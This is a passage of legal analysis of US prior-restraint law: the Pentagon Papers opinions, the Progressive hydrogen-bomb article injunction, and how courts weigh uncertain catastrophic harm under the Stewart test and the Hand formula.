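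White went less far. After reading the documents that the government considered most damaging, he was "confident" that publishing them would do "substantial damage to public interests". He still voted for the newspapers, because the government's burden was heavy and no statute authorized an injunction. But he warned them at length that they might face prosecution, and wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak for an injunction. One of his examples was section 798, which makes it a crime to publish classified information about codes and code-breaking. That section would not obviously cover a method that a private researcher discovered independently, because it applies only to classified information.

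White's "at least" suggests that he might have accepted a weaker showing if Congress had authorized the injunction. Bickel, arguing for the *Times*, similarly told the justices that he would "demand less of the statute" than of the President. Stewart wrote only that courts would have to decide whether such a law was constitutional. The government relied on such a law in 1979, when it sued a magazine under the Atomic Energy Act, which provides for injunctions. But a statute removes only the objection that Congress has not acted. Black and Douglas would have struck down such a statute, and Brennan gave no sign that one would have changed his vote.

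### The three dissents

The dissenters objected first to the speed of the litigation. Burger wrote that no judge at any level knew all the facts. The *Times* had spent three or four months studying the papers and then insisted on its right to publish without a day's delay. He also thought the newspaper should have reported that it possessed stolen documents, a duty that "rests on taxi drivers, Justices, and the New York Times". Harlan listed the filing times to show how little the justices could have read. The record in the *Times* case reached the Court at seven or eight o'clock the evening before argument. Blackmun would have let the newspapers print most of the study at once. He wanted a proper trial about the few documents the government called critical, because he feared that publishing them might lead to "the death of soldiers".

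Sims replies that the government had plenty of chances. The Defense Department had been reviewing the study since 1969, when a senator asked for its release. Gurfein and Gesell both heard secret testimony and asked for specific examples, and the government never asked Gurfein for more time. The government also caused much of its own trouble, since defense and State Department officials in New York refused to tell even its lawyers which documents were dangerous. This is a good answer for the trial courts but a weaker one for the Supreme Court, where Griswold had one night to prepare his secret brief.

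Harlan's approach would have changed the law far more than a slower timetable would have. A judge could ask only whether the subject was foreign relations and whether a cabinet secretary had personally concluded that disclosure would do irreparable damage. If both were true, the government would win, and the judge could not decide whether publication would do any harm.

### Which opinion counts as law

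Only two justices endorsed Stewart's test, and the usual reason given for following it comes from the Supreme Court's *Marks v. United States* (1977), an obscenity case. The defendants wanted to be judged under an older and more lenient definition of obscenity, which only three justices had ever supported. A lower court had concluded that the older definition was never law. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that when no rationale has five votes, the holding is the "position taken by those Members who concurred in the judgments on the narrowest grounds". Black and Douglas had voted with those three justices on broader grounds, much as they did in the Pentagon Papers case, and their votes did not stop the narrower position from becoming law.

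The same method gives an answer for the Pentagon Papers, though not a perfect one:

1. *Marks* counts only the justices who agreed with the result, so the three dissenters drop out and six remain.
2. Whenever the government fails Stewart's test, Black, Douglas and Brennan would refuse the injunction too. They would also refuse some that Stewart would allow. Stewart's ground is therefore narrower than theirs.
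3. Marshall's ground does not fit on the same scale, because he asked about the power of the courts and not about the size of the harm. Without a statute, he might refuse an injunction that Stewart would grant. With a statute that authorizes injunctions, his opinion gives no answer.

The safest reading is that the government must at least meet Stewart's test when no statute authorizes the injunction it seeks. It is less certain that the same test applies when Congress has authorized one, particularly since Stewart joined White's opinion.

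Sims also reasons that if the government had met Stewart's test, Stewart and White would have joined the three dissenters to form a majority for the injunction. This is a sensible prediction of how the 1971 Court would have voted, but under *Marks*, dissenters' votes do not count toward a holding.

Stearns (2021), in *Modeling Narrowest Grounds*, finds the Court's statements of the *Marks* rule inconsistent, although lower courts have to follow them. The justices agreed to clarify the rule in *Hughes v. United States*. In that case, Re (2018), in *Brief of Professor Richard M. Re as Amicus Curiae*, addressed whether they should abandon it. The justices then decided the case on other grounds and gave no guidance, which *Left at the Altar* criticizes.

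In practice, Stewart's words became the standard. Floyd Abrams, another of the *Times*'s lawyers, wrote ten years later that people generally cited the Stewart-White opinion as the test. In 1979 the judge in the hydrogen bomb case applied it to the government's evidence. Blackmun, who had dissented in 1971, came close to it in *CBS v. Davis* (1994), where he wrote that the harm must be "both great and certain". The full Court has not decided another government suit of this kind against a newspaper or magazine, so it has neither adopted nor rejected Stewart's sentence.

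### What each word requires

The justices wrote almost nothing in their opinions about what the documents contained, so Stewart's test is hard to apply to other material. The best evidence of what failed the test is the secret brief that Griswold filed on the morning of the argument. He had asked senior officials from the National Security Agency (NSA), the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff to tell him "what are the worst". He made a list of 41 items and cut it to 11. Sims published the brief, most of which the government had by then released, and compared its claims with the documents.

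"Surely" rules out testimony that a disclosure could or might do harm. A witness must be able to swear that it will, and give reasons a judge can check. Several of Griswold's items failed on this point alone. He wrote that printing an American estimate of Soviet reactions to the war "may strengthen" Soviet intelligence. The estimate listed obvious moves, such as sending a few volunteers or breaking off talks. In the Second Circuit, the government had warned that printing certain cables would "presumably" help an enemy break American codes. When Griswold asked the director of the NSA about this, the admiral told him that printing cables had not posed that risk since about 1935.

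"Direct" limits the number of steps between publication and harm. Griswold's strongest item was a set of four volumes on secret peace negotiations, in which countries such as Canada, Poland and Norway had carried messages. He feared that publication would offend these go-betweens and they would stop helping, so the talks would fail, the war would last longer and more soldiers would die. Bickel told the justices that such a chain, after a link or two, "gets involved with other causes operating in the same area". A long chain also makes it harder to prove that harm is certain. If each of five steps is 90 percent likely once the one before it has happened, the chance of reaching the end is about 59 percent. To shorten the chain, the government would have needed to name a negotiation in progress and show that it depended on a particular go-between, but Griswold did neither.

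Griswold most wanted to avoid the word "immediate". He urged the Court to require only "great and irreparable harm", because in diplomacy "things don't happen at 8:15 tomorrow morning". The law professor Archibald Cox later argued similarly that delay should usually matter only because it makes the harm less likely, except where it leaves time for public debate to settle the matter. Sims thinks this would invite lawsuits based on speculation about the distant future. But he also discusses a hard case, suggested to him by Griswold, in which terrorists have a nuclear device and a forthcoming article will let them set off an explosion that nobody can then stop but that will happen only months later. Sims suggests that the harm might count as occurring when it can no longer be prevented. That seems right, since waiting would gain the public nothing. The government would still have to prove that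 nobody could stop the explosion in those months.

"Irreparable" requires evidence that neither money nor a change of plan could repair the harm. The loss of a troopship qualifies, although Sims notes that the navy could sometimes prevent it by changing the sailing date. Griswold's weakest claim on this point was that printing an old telegram by Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, would end his usefulness on the American team at arms control talks. Illness had already kept Thompson out of that spring's round of talks, and another diplomat had taken his place. The damage must also be new. In the *Post* case, the government objected to the text of an intercepted radio message, but the newspaper's side showed that a Senate committee had already published it.

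The phrase "damage to our Nation or its people" specifies who must be harmed. At the argument, Stewart asked Bickel to imagine that the sealed record proved that publication would cause the deaths of 100 young men. Bickel conceded that he would not insist on publication, and agreed that the harm need not be of a "cosmic nature". (The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups supporting the newspapers were so alarmed that they tried to file a different answer the same day.) The death of identifiable Americans is therefore probably enough, even if the country as a whole is in no danger. Offending an ally or embarrassing an official is not enough. Griswold's list included unflattering remarks about South Korea and Thailand, and confidential talks between South Vietnam and Laos, but he did not show that anyone would suffer more than offense or a breach of confidence.

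Sims concludes that the case turned on the negotiating volumes, and that the government could not block their publication because the harm was neither direct nor immediate. He argues that Stewart and White accepted that serious harm was likely, citing White's confidence that there would be "substantial damage" and Stewart's statement that the executive was "correct with respect to some of the documents". The evidence about White is good. Stewart, however, was referring to the executive's claim that the documents should not "in the national interest" be published, which is much weaker than a claim that harm was certain. Stewart may also have found the proof of certainty lacking. No justice named the negotiating volumes, so Sims infers their importance from the weakness of everything else on the list.

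### Griswold's later view of the danger

In 1989 Griswold wrote in the *Washington Post* that, as far as he could see, the newspapers' articles had not posed even a "trace of a threat" to national security. He added that the government classified far too much, and that officials who did so were mainly worried about embarrassment. The Justice Department had also had difficulty identifying harm from the publication. Five months after the ruling, as the department prepared to prosecute Ellsberg, one of its senior officials complained that the Defense Department's latest damage report was "totally inadequate".

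Griswold qualified his view two years later, after learning at a seminar in April 1991 that Ellsberg had never given the newspapers the four negotiating volumes. He now called the ruling "a sort of phantom decision", because the newspapers did not have the material that had worried him most. Sims points out that the *Times* had told its readers on the first day that it lacked the section on secret diplomacy. The omission also makes little legal difference, because Griswold had put those volumes at the top of his list and the justices lifted the restraints without excluding them.

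The absence of damage shows that the government was wrong about the documents the newspapers printed. It cannot show whether the negotiating volumes would have done damage in 1971, because they did not become generally available until 1983, long after the war. The leak may also have harmed the NSA's work. Two paragraphs on that work were still secret when Sims wrote, and he cites a history of the agency by James Bamford, which describes a program that listened to Soviet leaders' car telephones. According to Bamford, the intercepted conversations became much duller after reports that the Soviet embassy had received a copy of the papers. If those reports were true, the leak did some harm, but an injunction against two newspapers would not have prevented it.

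## United States v. Progressive: an injunction against an article on the hydrogen bomb

In March 1979, at the federal government's request, a judge in Milwaukee forbade *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly from Madison, Wisconsin, to publish the technical parts of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Supreme Court had refused the government this kind of order in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971. The article's author, a freelance writer named Howard Morland, had worked out its contents from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, not from leaked documents. The case is the leading example of an American court stopping a private person from publishing technical information because it was too dangerous.

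Morland had taken only a few science courses as an undergraduate. In 1978 the magazine's editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked him to write about nuclear secrecy, which they thought kept the public out of decisions about the arms race. He spent six months visiting weapons facilities with the Department of Energy's permission and asking experts whether his diagrams looked right. He argued that if an amateur could work out how the hydrogen bomb worked, secrecy was keeping that knowledge from voters rather than from foreign governments, so his argument depended on getting the physics right.

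Day sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, who later supported the magazine in court and told the story in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). Most thought the article harmless, but George Stanford worried that it would take the mystique out of the bomb and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he sent it to the Department of Energy. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy.

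The officials replied that the article contained secrets. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, they wanted about a fifth of it removed and offered to help rewrite those passages, but the magazine formally rejected the offer. On March 7 its lawyer told the department that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a restraining order. The government sued the next day.

### Secret from the moment it exists

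The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

Section 2274 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, sets a maximum sentence of life in prison for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. The maximum is ten years if the person only has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data in either way. Both penalties apply whether the person obtained the data "lawfully or unlawfully". Section 2280, *Injunction proceedings*, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate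 the act. The judge "may" grant the order but does not have to.

Most official secrets are created when an official classifies information that the government holds, but information is Restricted Data solely because of its subject. If a physicist in a private office derives a fact about weapon design from textbooks, the fact is "data concerning" design as soon as she writes it down, even if no official has ever seen it. The same would be true of weapon data produced by an AI model. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified". Goodale (1979) pointed out in *'Born Classified'*, while the case was pending, that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified Morland's information or leaked it.

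The government's lawyers argued that without this reading, a discovery could spread before any official had a chance to assess it, and that Congress had accepted the reading by leaving it alone for decades. But Restricted Data, read this way, includes much harmless work. Alexander DeVolpi, one of the Argonne physicists, had used only unclassified sources to write a book on whether plutonium could be made unfit for bombs, and under a literal reading the whole book was Restricted Data. In the *Progressive* case, officials censored an answer that a student had given Morland at a talk in an Alabama dormitory. The crime is narrower than the category because it requires intent or "reason to believe", though a prosecutor need only show an expected advantage, however small, to some foreign nation.

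### A case decided on paper

The judge in Madison disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. On March 9, after hearing lawyers for both sides, Warren issued a temporary restraining order. He said he would want to think hard before he "gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda, and added, "You can't speak freely when you are dead." Much of the press sympathized with the government at first. The *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint tolerable for a monthly magazine, but by March 25 it had decided the government had not proved its case.

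Both sides asked for more time, so the order stayed in force until a hearing on March 26. Warren relied on written statements, and nobody cross-examined the experts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had suggested that he appoint an independent panel to advise him, but he thought this would only add to the opinions he already had.

Much of the evidence was secret, even from the defendants. Morland and the editors declined security clearances because they would have had to promise not to reveal what they read. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what the government had filed. Five physicists who supported the magazine could not legally read the article they were defending. The Justice Department had refused clearances to three, and the other two had declined on principle to accept one.

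In a sealed filing, two government experts claimed that Morland must have had a great deal of guidance from someone with access to secret designs. DeVolpi and colleagues think this accusation strongly affected Warren, but they found nothing in the government's analysis to justify it. Morland denied the accusation, and the government never prosecuted anyone.

Before ruling, Warren offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They did not agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction.

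### What the experts swore

*The United States vs. The Progressive* (1979) reprints excerpts from the sworn statements on both sides. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance admitted that he lacked the training to judge the article himself. Relying on the government's scientists, he swore that publication would "substantially increase the risk" that more countries would get hydrogen bombs, or get them sooner. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, who had a doctorate in physics, also swore that the risk would increase substantially.

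The most influential witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb. He thought the article correctly described the essentials of the weapon, despite some technical errors, and that the public literature did not reveal them. Jack Rosengren, a weapons physicist, swore that the article went "far beyond any other publication". Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, said he personally reviewed everything in print on the subject and would have noticed if the information had appeared.

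On the other side, Theodore Postol of Argonne swore that any competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions from a diagram in the *Encyclopedia Americana* within hours rather than years. Postol had never worked on weapons, so he could not say whether those conclusions were correct. Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at Livermore, could judge them, and he agreed that the basic principles were deducible from public sources. He added that disclosing the details that were not deducible would not significantly affect national security, and he called Rosengren's statement misleading.

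Bethe and Kidder continued the argument in private letters that never reached the court. *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (Morland, 2002) introduces them. Kidder sent Bethe published articles that he believed together gave the secret away. Bethe replied that a foreign scientist might get the idea by combining two of them, but would have to be "very astute", and that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. Kidder also tried to show him a 1977 letter from Livermore's classification officer, who reported that German scientists without clearances were already discussing an idea the United States still treated as secret. Officials had not yet given Bethe the letter when he answered.

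By then the two men largely agreed about what each article contained, but they disagreed about whether someone abroad would find the right articles, read them together and see what they implied. A Nobel Prize in physics gives a witness no special authority on that question. Cross-examination might have shown Warren that the central dispute was about the behavior of foreign scientists.

### Warren's reasoning

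Warren set out his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), an opinion of March 26 followed two days later by formal findings. His argument ran as follows:

1. Courts presume that a prior restraint is invalid, but *Near v. Minnesota* left a very narrow exception for national security.
2. The article contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not public. It was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. It could nevertheless help a medium-sized nation avoid blind alleys and build one sooner.
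3. The public did not need these details to debate nuclear policy.
4. The Pentagon Papers were different. They were history, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorized an injunction.
5. A mistaken refusal to stop the article could be far worse than a mistaken injunction.
6. The technical passages were therefore comparable to wartime troop movements, and the government had satisfied both the Atomic Energy Act and the Stewart test.

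He added that he would have granted the injunction even without the act.

The contrast with the Pentagon Papers is persuasive on the first point, since a weapons program can use a working principle in ways it can't use a history of American policy. The second point is wrong about the 1971 decision. Justice White voted for the newspapers even though he expected substantial damage, so Warren understated the harm that at least one member of the majority was willing to accept.

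### A harm that would take years

Warren restated the Stewart test as "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", leaving out the word "surely". He found that publication "will result in" such harm by speeding up other countries' weapons programs. But his supporting findings were weaker: the article "could provide" enough information to help a medium-sized nation, and "could materially reduce" the time that certain countries needed. In his legal conclusions he wrote of a "likelihood" of injury, and Vance and Brown had sworn only to an increased risk. On this evidence, the government had shown that harm was possible, perhaps probable, but not sure.

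It is also hard to call the harm immediate. According to one of the government's own affidavits, the countries that had hydrogen bombs had taken two to nine years to develop them after their first atomic explosion. Bethe worried most about South Africa and Argentina, and somewhat less about India and Brazil. He acknowledged that none of them except India yet had an atomic bomb. South Africa would have had to build one, then develop a hydrogen bomb, and then use it or threaten to, so other governments would have had years to intervene. Kidder thought the real limit on the spread of nuclear weapons was access to plutonium and enriched uranium, which governments could still control after the article appeared.

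The government could answer that the damage was the loss of the secret itself, which would happen on publication and be irreversible. Sims's suggestion that a harm might count as occurring once nobody can prevent it lends this some support, but it does not fit a weapons program that other countries can still obstruct. And if losing a secret is damage enough, every disclosure causes immediate damage and the word "immediate" excludes nothing. Warren's own example was Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons, which came too late to affect the outcome of the Second World War. It shows that delaying a weapon can be valuable, but that does not make a harm that is years away immediate.

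### What was already public

Warren accepted that some of the information was in print, but he thought Morland had added something by recognizing which pieces mattered and putting them together. He compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The comparison also helps the defense, because a government that wanted a hydrogen bomb would employ physicists, who would be better at this than a freelance writer with a few college science courses. The magazine's lawyers quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had held in an Espionage Act case that condensing and rearranging information that is already public does not give a foreign country an "advantage" in the sense Congress meant.

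The defendants soon had stronger evidence. An ACLU researcher found a Livermore weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. The government had declassified it and at least one other Livermore report by mistake. The public had been able to read them for several years, although Livermore's director, Batzel, had been sure that nothing of the kind was public. Government lawyers agreed in writing that one of these reports revealed all three concepts they had called the essential secret of the bomb.

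Warren still refused to lift the injunction. In his second opinion (June 15, 1979), he held that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the "public domain", because officials had removed them as soon as they discovered it. He also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles as too speculative. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, the government classified this opinion and would not let the defendants read it.

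Warren relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. That rule makes sense for rumors, since readers cannot tell whether they are true, but it is a poor fit for official weapons reports in a library. More importantly, he wrote that he could not tell "one way or another" whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the information. The government had to prove that publication would cause the damage, and it had not done so if the judge did not know whether the secret was already out.

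### What the statute added

Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case. Justices Marshall and White had objected in that 1971 case that Congress had not authorized an injunction. That objection did not apply here, because the act made the disclosure a crime and provided for injunctions.

The magazine's lawyers disputed even this. Section 2280 grants a general power to stop violations of any part of the act and does not mention the press. Warren read "communicates, transmits or discloses" in section 2274 to include publishing in a magazine. Judge Gurfein had read similar words in the Espionage Act more narrowly in 1971, but Warren's reading is more natural for the Atomic Energy Act, because someone who prints a secret plainly discloses it.

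But Congress cannot lower a constitutional standard by passing a law. The magazine argued that the act would be unconstitutional unless the government also had to prove harm of the kind required in the Pentagon Papers case. The act itself requires much less, only that a publisher have reason to believe that the data will give "an advantage to any foreign nation", which could be a friendly one. If that were enough for an injunction, the government could stop a magazine from printing a reactor calculation that would save Canada money.

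Warren found that the government had met both the statute's requirements and the Stewart test, so he did not rule on whether the statute lowered the standard for an injunction. His decision is therefore weak support for the view that Congress can make injunctions easier to get.

### Two possible mistakes

In the best-known part of the opinion, Warren compares the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights" and issue, as far as he knew, the first injunction of its kind in American history. If he wrongly allowed it, he might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Later courts and legislatures can correct legal errors, but deaths are irreversible. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

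Judge Warren's soundest point was that the harm would be irreversible, which is a good reason for caution. But he compared a loss that was certain with the worst imaginable outcome, and never estimated how likely that outcome was. He also did not separate the existing danger of nuclear war from the danger that Morland's article would add, which was the only danger relevant to his decision. By his own account, the article might save time for a country that already had the industry and scientists needed to build a hydrogen bomb. Without some estimate of probability, the same comparison would justify stopping any publication that a credible official could connect to a large enough disaster.

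The judge was also inconsistent about how much an injunction would harm the defendants. In his opinion of March 26, he wrote that it would curtail their rights "in a drastic and substantial fashion", but in his findings of March 28, he wrote that it would not substantially harm them.

### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

The defendants' lawyers waited two weeks to file a notice of appeal and took 81 days over their opening brief. They then asked for a quick hearing, just before the appeals court's summer recess. On July 2, in *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to order one because the defendants had lost any right to a faster hearing by delaying. A dissenting opinion argued that appellate courts should review an injunction against publication without unnecessary delay, whatever the parties had done. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago,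 heard the case in September. By then the government was also arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

Meanwhile the secret was spreading, partly because of the lawsuit. The Argonne physicists complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that officials had confirmed in public affidavits that Morland was essentially right, which no outsider could otherwise have known. (The government admitted in a sealed memorandum that bringing the suit had this effect.) The Department of Energy classified the letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it.

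Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. The winner would be the first entrant whose design the department classified. In August he described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, without having seen Morland's article. The department classified this letter too, and got a restraining order to stop the *Daily Californian* from publishing it. On September 16 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published it. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* the next day.

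*The Progressive*'s editors reported in *Wrestling with Leviathan* (1979) that they were resisting the government's attempt to have the case declared moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide, and to keep some of the court papers secret forever. The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days. The magazine printed Morland's article in its November issue, and a year after the withdrawal the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

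### How much weight the decision carries

The government's best argument can be made without Warren's wording of the Stewart test. Twenty-six years after the first American hydrogen bomb, only five countries had one, so the knowledge was evidently hard to acquire. Bethe, who was not an official with an embarrassment to hide, believed that the article would give the main idea to countries that might not find it on their own. The magazine could have published four-fifths of the article, including all its political arguments. Even a few years' delay in the spread of such a weapon might be worth more than the withheld passages. If a court waited for certain proof, it would learn of its mistake only when another country tested a bomb.

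The critics have a better account of what happened. Morland needed six months and no classified documents, and Hansen then produced his own, weaker design as a hobby. The government's own reports had been in a public library. The technical details also had a political purpose, because Morland could show that the secrecy was hollow only by showing what he had found. Neither South Africa nor Argentina later tested a hydrogen bomb. That proves little about the original risk, since both countries had other reasons not to build one, but it gives no support to Warren's finding that the damage would be immediate.

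The critics were right under the law at the time. The government showed a serious risk, spread over many years, but Stewart's standard required near certainty. The government's best argument supports a different standard for cases where the possible harm is catastrophic. Warren applied something like that standard but described it as Stewart's.

Judge Warren's decision was a preliminary ruling by a trial court, so it does not bind any other judge, even in the same district. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) disposes of the appeal in one word, "Dismissed". By withdrawing, the government avoided a possible defeat and left the "born secret" reading of the act intact. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says Warren's opinion continues to provide precedent, which is true only in the sense that lawyers can cite it and judges may find it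 persuasive.

The Progressive case suggests how a judge is likely to behave. Warren began with the heavy presumption against prior restraint, knew that he was making history and hoped the parties would settle. He still granted the injunction after two cabinet secretaries and a Nobel laureate warned that hydrogen bombs could spread. A judge who heard similar testimony about another technology might do the same. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group, told Warren that such a conflict could arise over recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. But no law makes a discovery in biology or cryptography secret from the moment someone makes it. Warren considered the existence of such a law for nuclear weapons the most vital difference between Morland's article and the Pentagon Papers, and the government would have to win without one.

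## How courts weigh an uncertain risk of catastrophe

American judges have used two rules to decide when a danger justifies stopping speech, and the rules can give opposite answers when a disaster is possible but unlikely. The Stewart test requires the government to prove that disclosure will "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Under the Hand formula, a judge weighs the size of a harm against its probability, so a grave enough harm might justify a restraint even if it is unlikely. The Supreme Court has never clearly chosen between them. In its fullest discussion of the question, it quoted the Hand formula but ruled against the restraint because the harm was not certain enough.

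### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, wrote the formula in a criminal case. In 1949 a jury convicted Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to conspire to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Since 1919 the Supreme Court had asked in such cases whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may prevent. The party's doctrine was to wait for a favorable moment, such as a financial crisis, which made it hard to call the danger present.

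Hand (1950), in *United States v. Dennis et al*, read "clear and present danger" as requiring courts to ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", justifies as much interference with speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. He deliberately wrote "improbability" instead of "remoteness". If two disasters are equally likely, he argued, it is irrational to prevent the one due now and tolerate the one due later, unless we are indifferent to the people who come after us. Delay still matters because something may intervene in the meantime and long-range predictions are less reliable.

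Hand treated the probability of harm as a question of fact. He thought that weighing the harm, discounted by its improbability, against the repression of speech was a choice between interests that a legislature would normally make, and that a judge must make it if the legislature has not.

Hand then applied the formula without estimating anything. He pointed to the party's discipline, the Communist movements in western Europe and the Berlin blockade of 1948, and did not see how anyone could ask for "a more probable danger" short of the eve of war. Little of this concerned how much the eleven defendants' teaching would add to the risk. According to vLex's *Dennis v. United States*, the government had presented no evidence that the defendants had created a present danger of revolution, and Hand restated the test to avoid that problem.

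According to Teaching American History's *Dennis v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951 by six votes to two, and the justices wrote five separate opinions. Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's wording, but only three other justices joined him, so the formula did not yet have a majority.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court made immediacy a separate requirement again. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, for a rally speech in which he talked of taking revenge on the government. The Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is also likely to produce it. Under that rule, a small chance of revolution some years away cannot support a conviction, however terrible the revolution would be. The Court did not overrule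 *Dennis*, but prosecutors could hardly win the same case today.

*Brandenburg* concerns advocacy, so it does not settle the case of a scientist who reports a hazardous method without urging anyone to use it. Her lawyers would say that she deserves at least as much protection as a Klansman who hints at violence. The government would reply that the reason for the imminence rule does not apply, because people have time to argue against a call for violence next year, but argument cannot stop a working weapon design from working. The government has the stronger argument, although time also allows people to build defenses, which can matter as much as debate.

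### Nebraska Press and its three questions

Seven years after *Brandenburg*, the Court returned to Hand's formula, this time in a prior restraint case. On October 18, 1975, police found six members of the Kellie family murdered in their home in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. They arrested a suspect, Erwin Simants, the next morning. As reporters gathered, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer jointly asked a county judge to limit coverage so that Simants could have an impartial jury. The judge took no evidence, and nobody appeared for the press. He issued an order on October 22 and held a public preliminary hearing the same day.

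The trial judge, Hugh Stuart, replaced the first order with his own on October 27. Until a jury was in place, the press could not report five subjects, among them Simants's confession and a note he had written on the night of the murders, or exactly what the order prohibited. The Nebraska Supreme Court later narrowed the ban to confessions, admissions and other facts "strongly implicative" of Simants. The restraints ended on January 7, 1976, eleven weeks after the first order, and a jury then convicted Simants.

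The U.S. Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case while the order was still in force. It went on to decide it after the order expired, because orders like this are too short-lived for it to review in time. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), all nine justices agreed that the order was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Burger, writing for five of them, quoted Hand's formula and broke it into three questions:

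1. How much news coverage would there be before the trial, and of what kind?
2. Would other measures be likely to reduce its effects?
3. How effectively would a restraining order prevent the danger?

Burger thought Stuart had good reason to expect intense coverage, but Stuart had found only that the coverage "could" harm the defendant's rights. Stuart was predicting how prospective jurors would react to articles not yet written, and Burger called this speculation about "factors unknown and unknowable".

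The answer to the second question, whether other measures could have protected the trial, was worse for the order. Stuart could have postponed the trial, moved it, questioned the jurors closely, instructed them firmly or isolated them once they were sworn. He had not found that these steps would fail. Nebraska law allowed a trial to move only to a neighboring county, where people had seen the same news. Burger answered that Lincoln County and its neighbors together had more than 80,000 people, and that such a state law must sometimes give way to the right to a fair trial.

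He also doubted that the order would work. A Nebraska court had limited power over publishers elsewhere, and nobody could list in advance every fact that might prejudice a juror. In a town of 850, rumors would spread without any newspaper and might do more damage than accurate reports.

Burger concluded that the harm was grave, but that nobody had shown its probability "with the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require". This fits awkwardly with the formula he had just quoted, because a court that acts only on nearly certain harms has almost no improbability to discount. He did not say what degree of certainty he meant, and he declined to rule out that a future case might meet it.

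The separate opinions are more specific. Justice Powell would have required a "high likelihood" that publicity would directly and irreparably prevent the seating of an impartial jury. Justice Brennan, joined by Stewart and Marshall, would never have allowed a prior restraint to protect a trial. In his view, as quoted by Justia, only "virtually certain, direct, and immediate" harm to the nation might justify a restraint. Stewart therefore joined a stricter opinion when he could have endorsed the Hand formula for prior restraints. Still, five justices backed the formula in a prior restraint case, while only Stewart and White ever signed the Stewart test.

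Burger's questions apply easily to a hazardous finding. A judge would ask how likely and how grave the harm would be if the researcher published, whether the government could reduce the danger in another way, such as by repairing vulnerable computers first, and whether an order silencing her would keep the method from people who would misuse it. Courts usually refuse orders that would achieve nothing. To answer the last two questions, the judge must compare the danger under an order with the danger without one, which Judge Warren did not do when he weighed his two possible mistakes in the *Progressive* case.

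### "Both great and certain"

The argument for requiring near certainty rests partly on an opinion that one justice wrote within a day or so. In January 1994, Federal Beef Processors, a South Dakota meat-packing company, sued to stop the CBS program *48 Hours* from showing footage of its plant. An employee had worn a hidden camera for one shift, for a report on unsanitary practices in the industry. On February 7, a state judge issued a preliminary injunction after finding that the broadcast "could" lead national chains to stop buying the company's beef and force the plant to close. CBS wanted to broadcast on February 9, but the state's supreme court refused to suspend the injunction and scheduled a hearing for late March.

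That day Blackmun (1994), in *CBS Inc. v. Davis*, suspended the injunction. He wrote that the Supreme Court had allowed such restraints only where the harm is "both great and certain" and less intrusive measures cannot mitigate it. The state judge had found only that harm "could" result, which did not meet that standard. If CBS had broken the law to get the footage, the company that sought the injunction could sue for damages.

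Blackmun cited a page of *Nebraska Press* for the requirement that the harm be both great and certain. That page contains the Hand formula and the three questions, but it does not say that the harm must be certain. The nearest support, Burger's remark about the "degree of certainty", comes several pages later and does not specify the degree. Blackmun was acting alone on an emergency request, and he warned that his discussion was "necessarily brief". The harm at issue was a company's lost sales, which could hardly have justified a restraint under either rule. His sentence fairly summarizes how the Court's cases had come out, but it is weak authority for refusing to consider a one-in-ten chance of mass death.

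### A worked example

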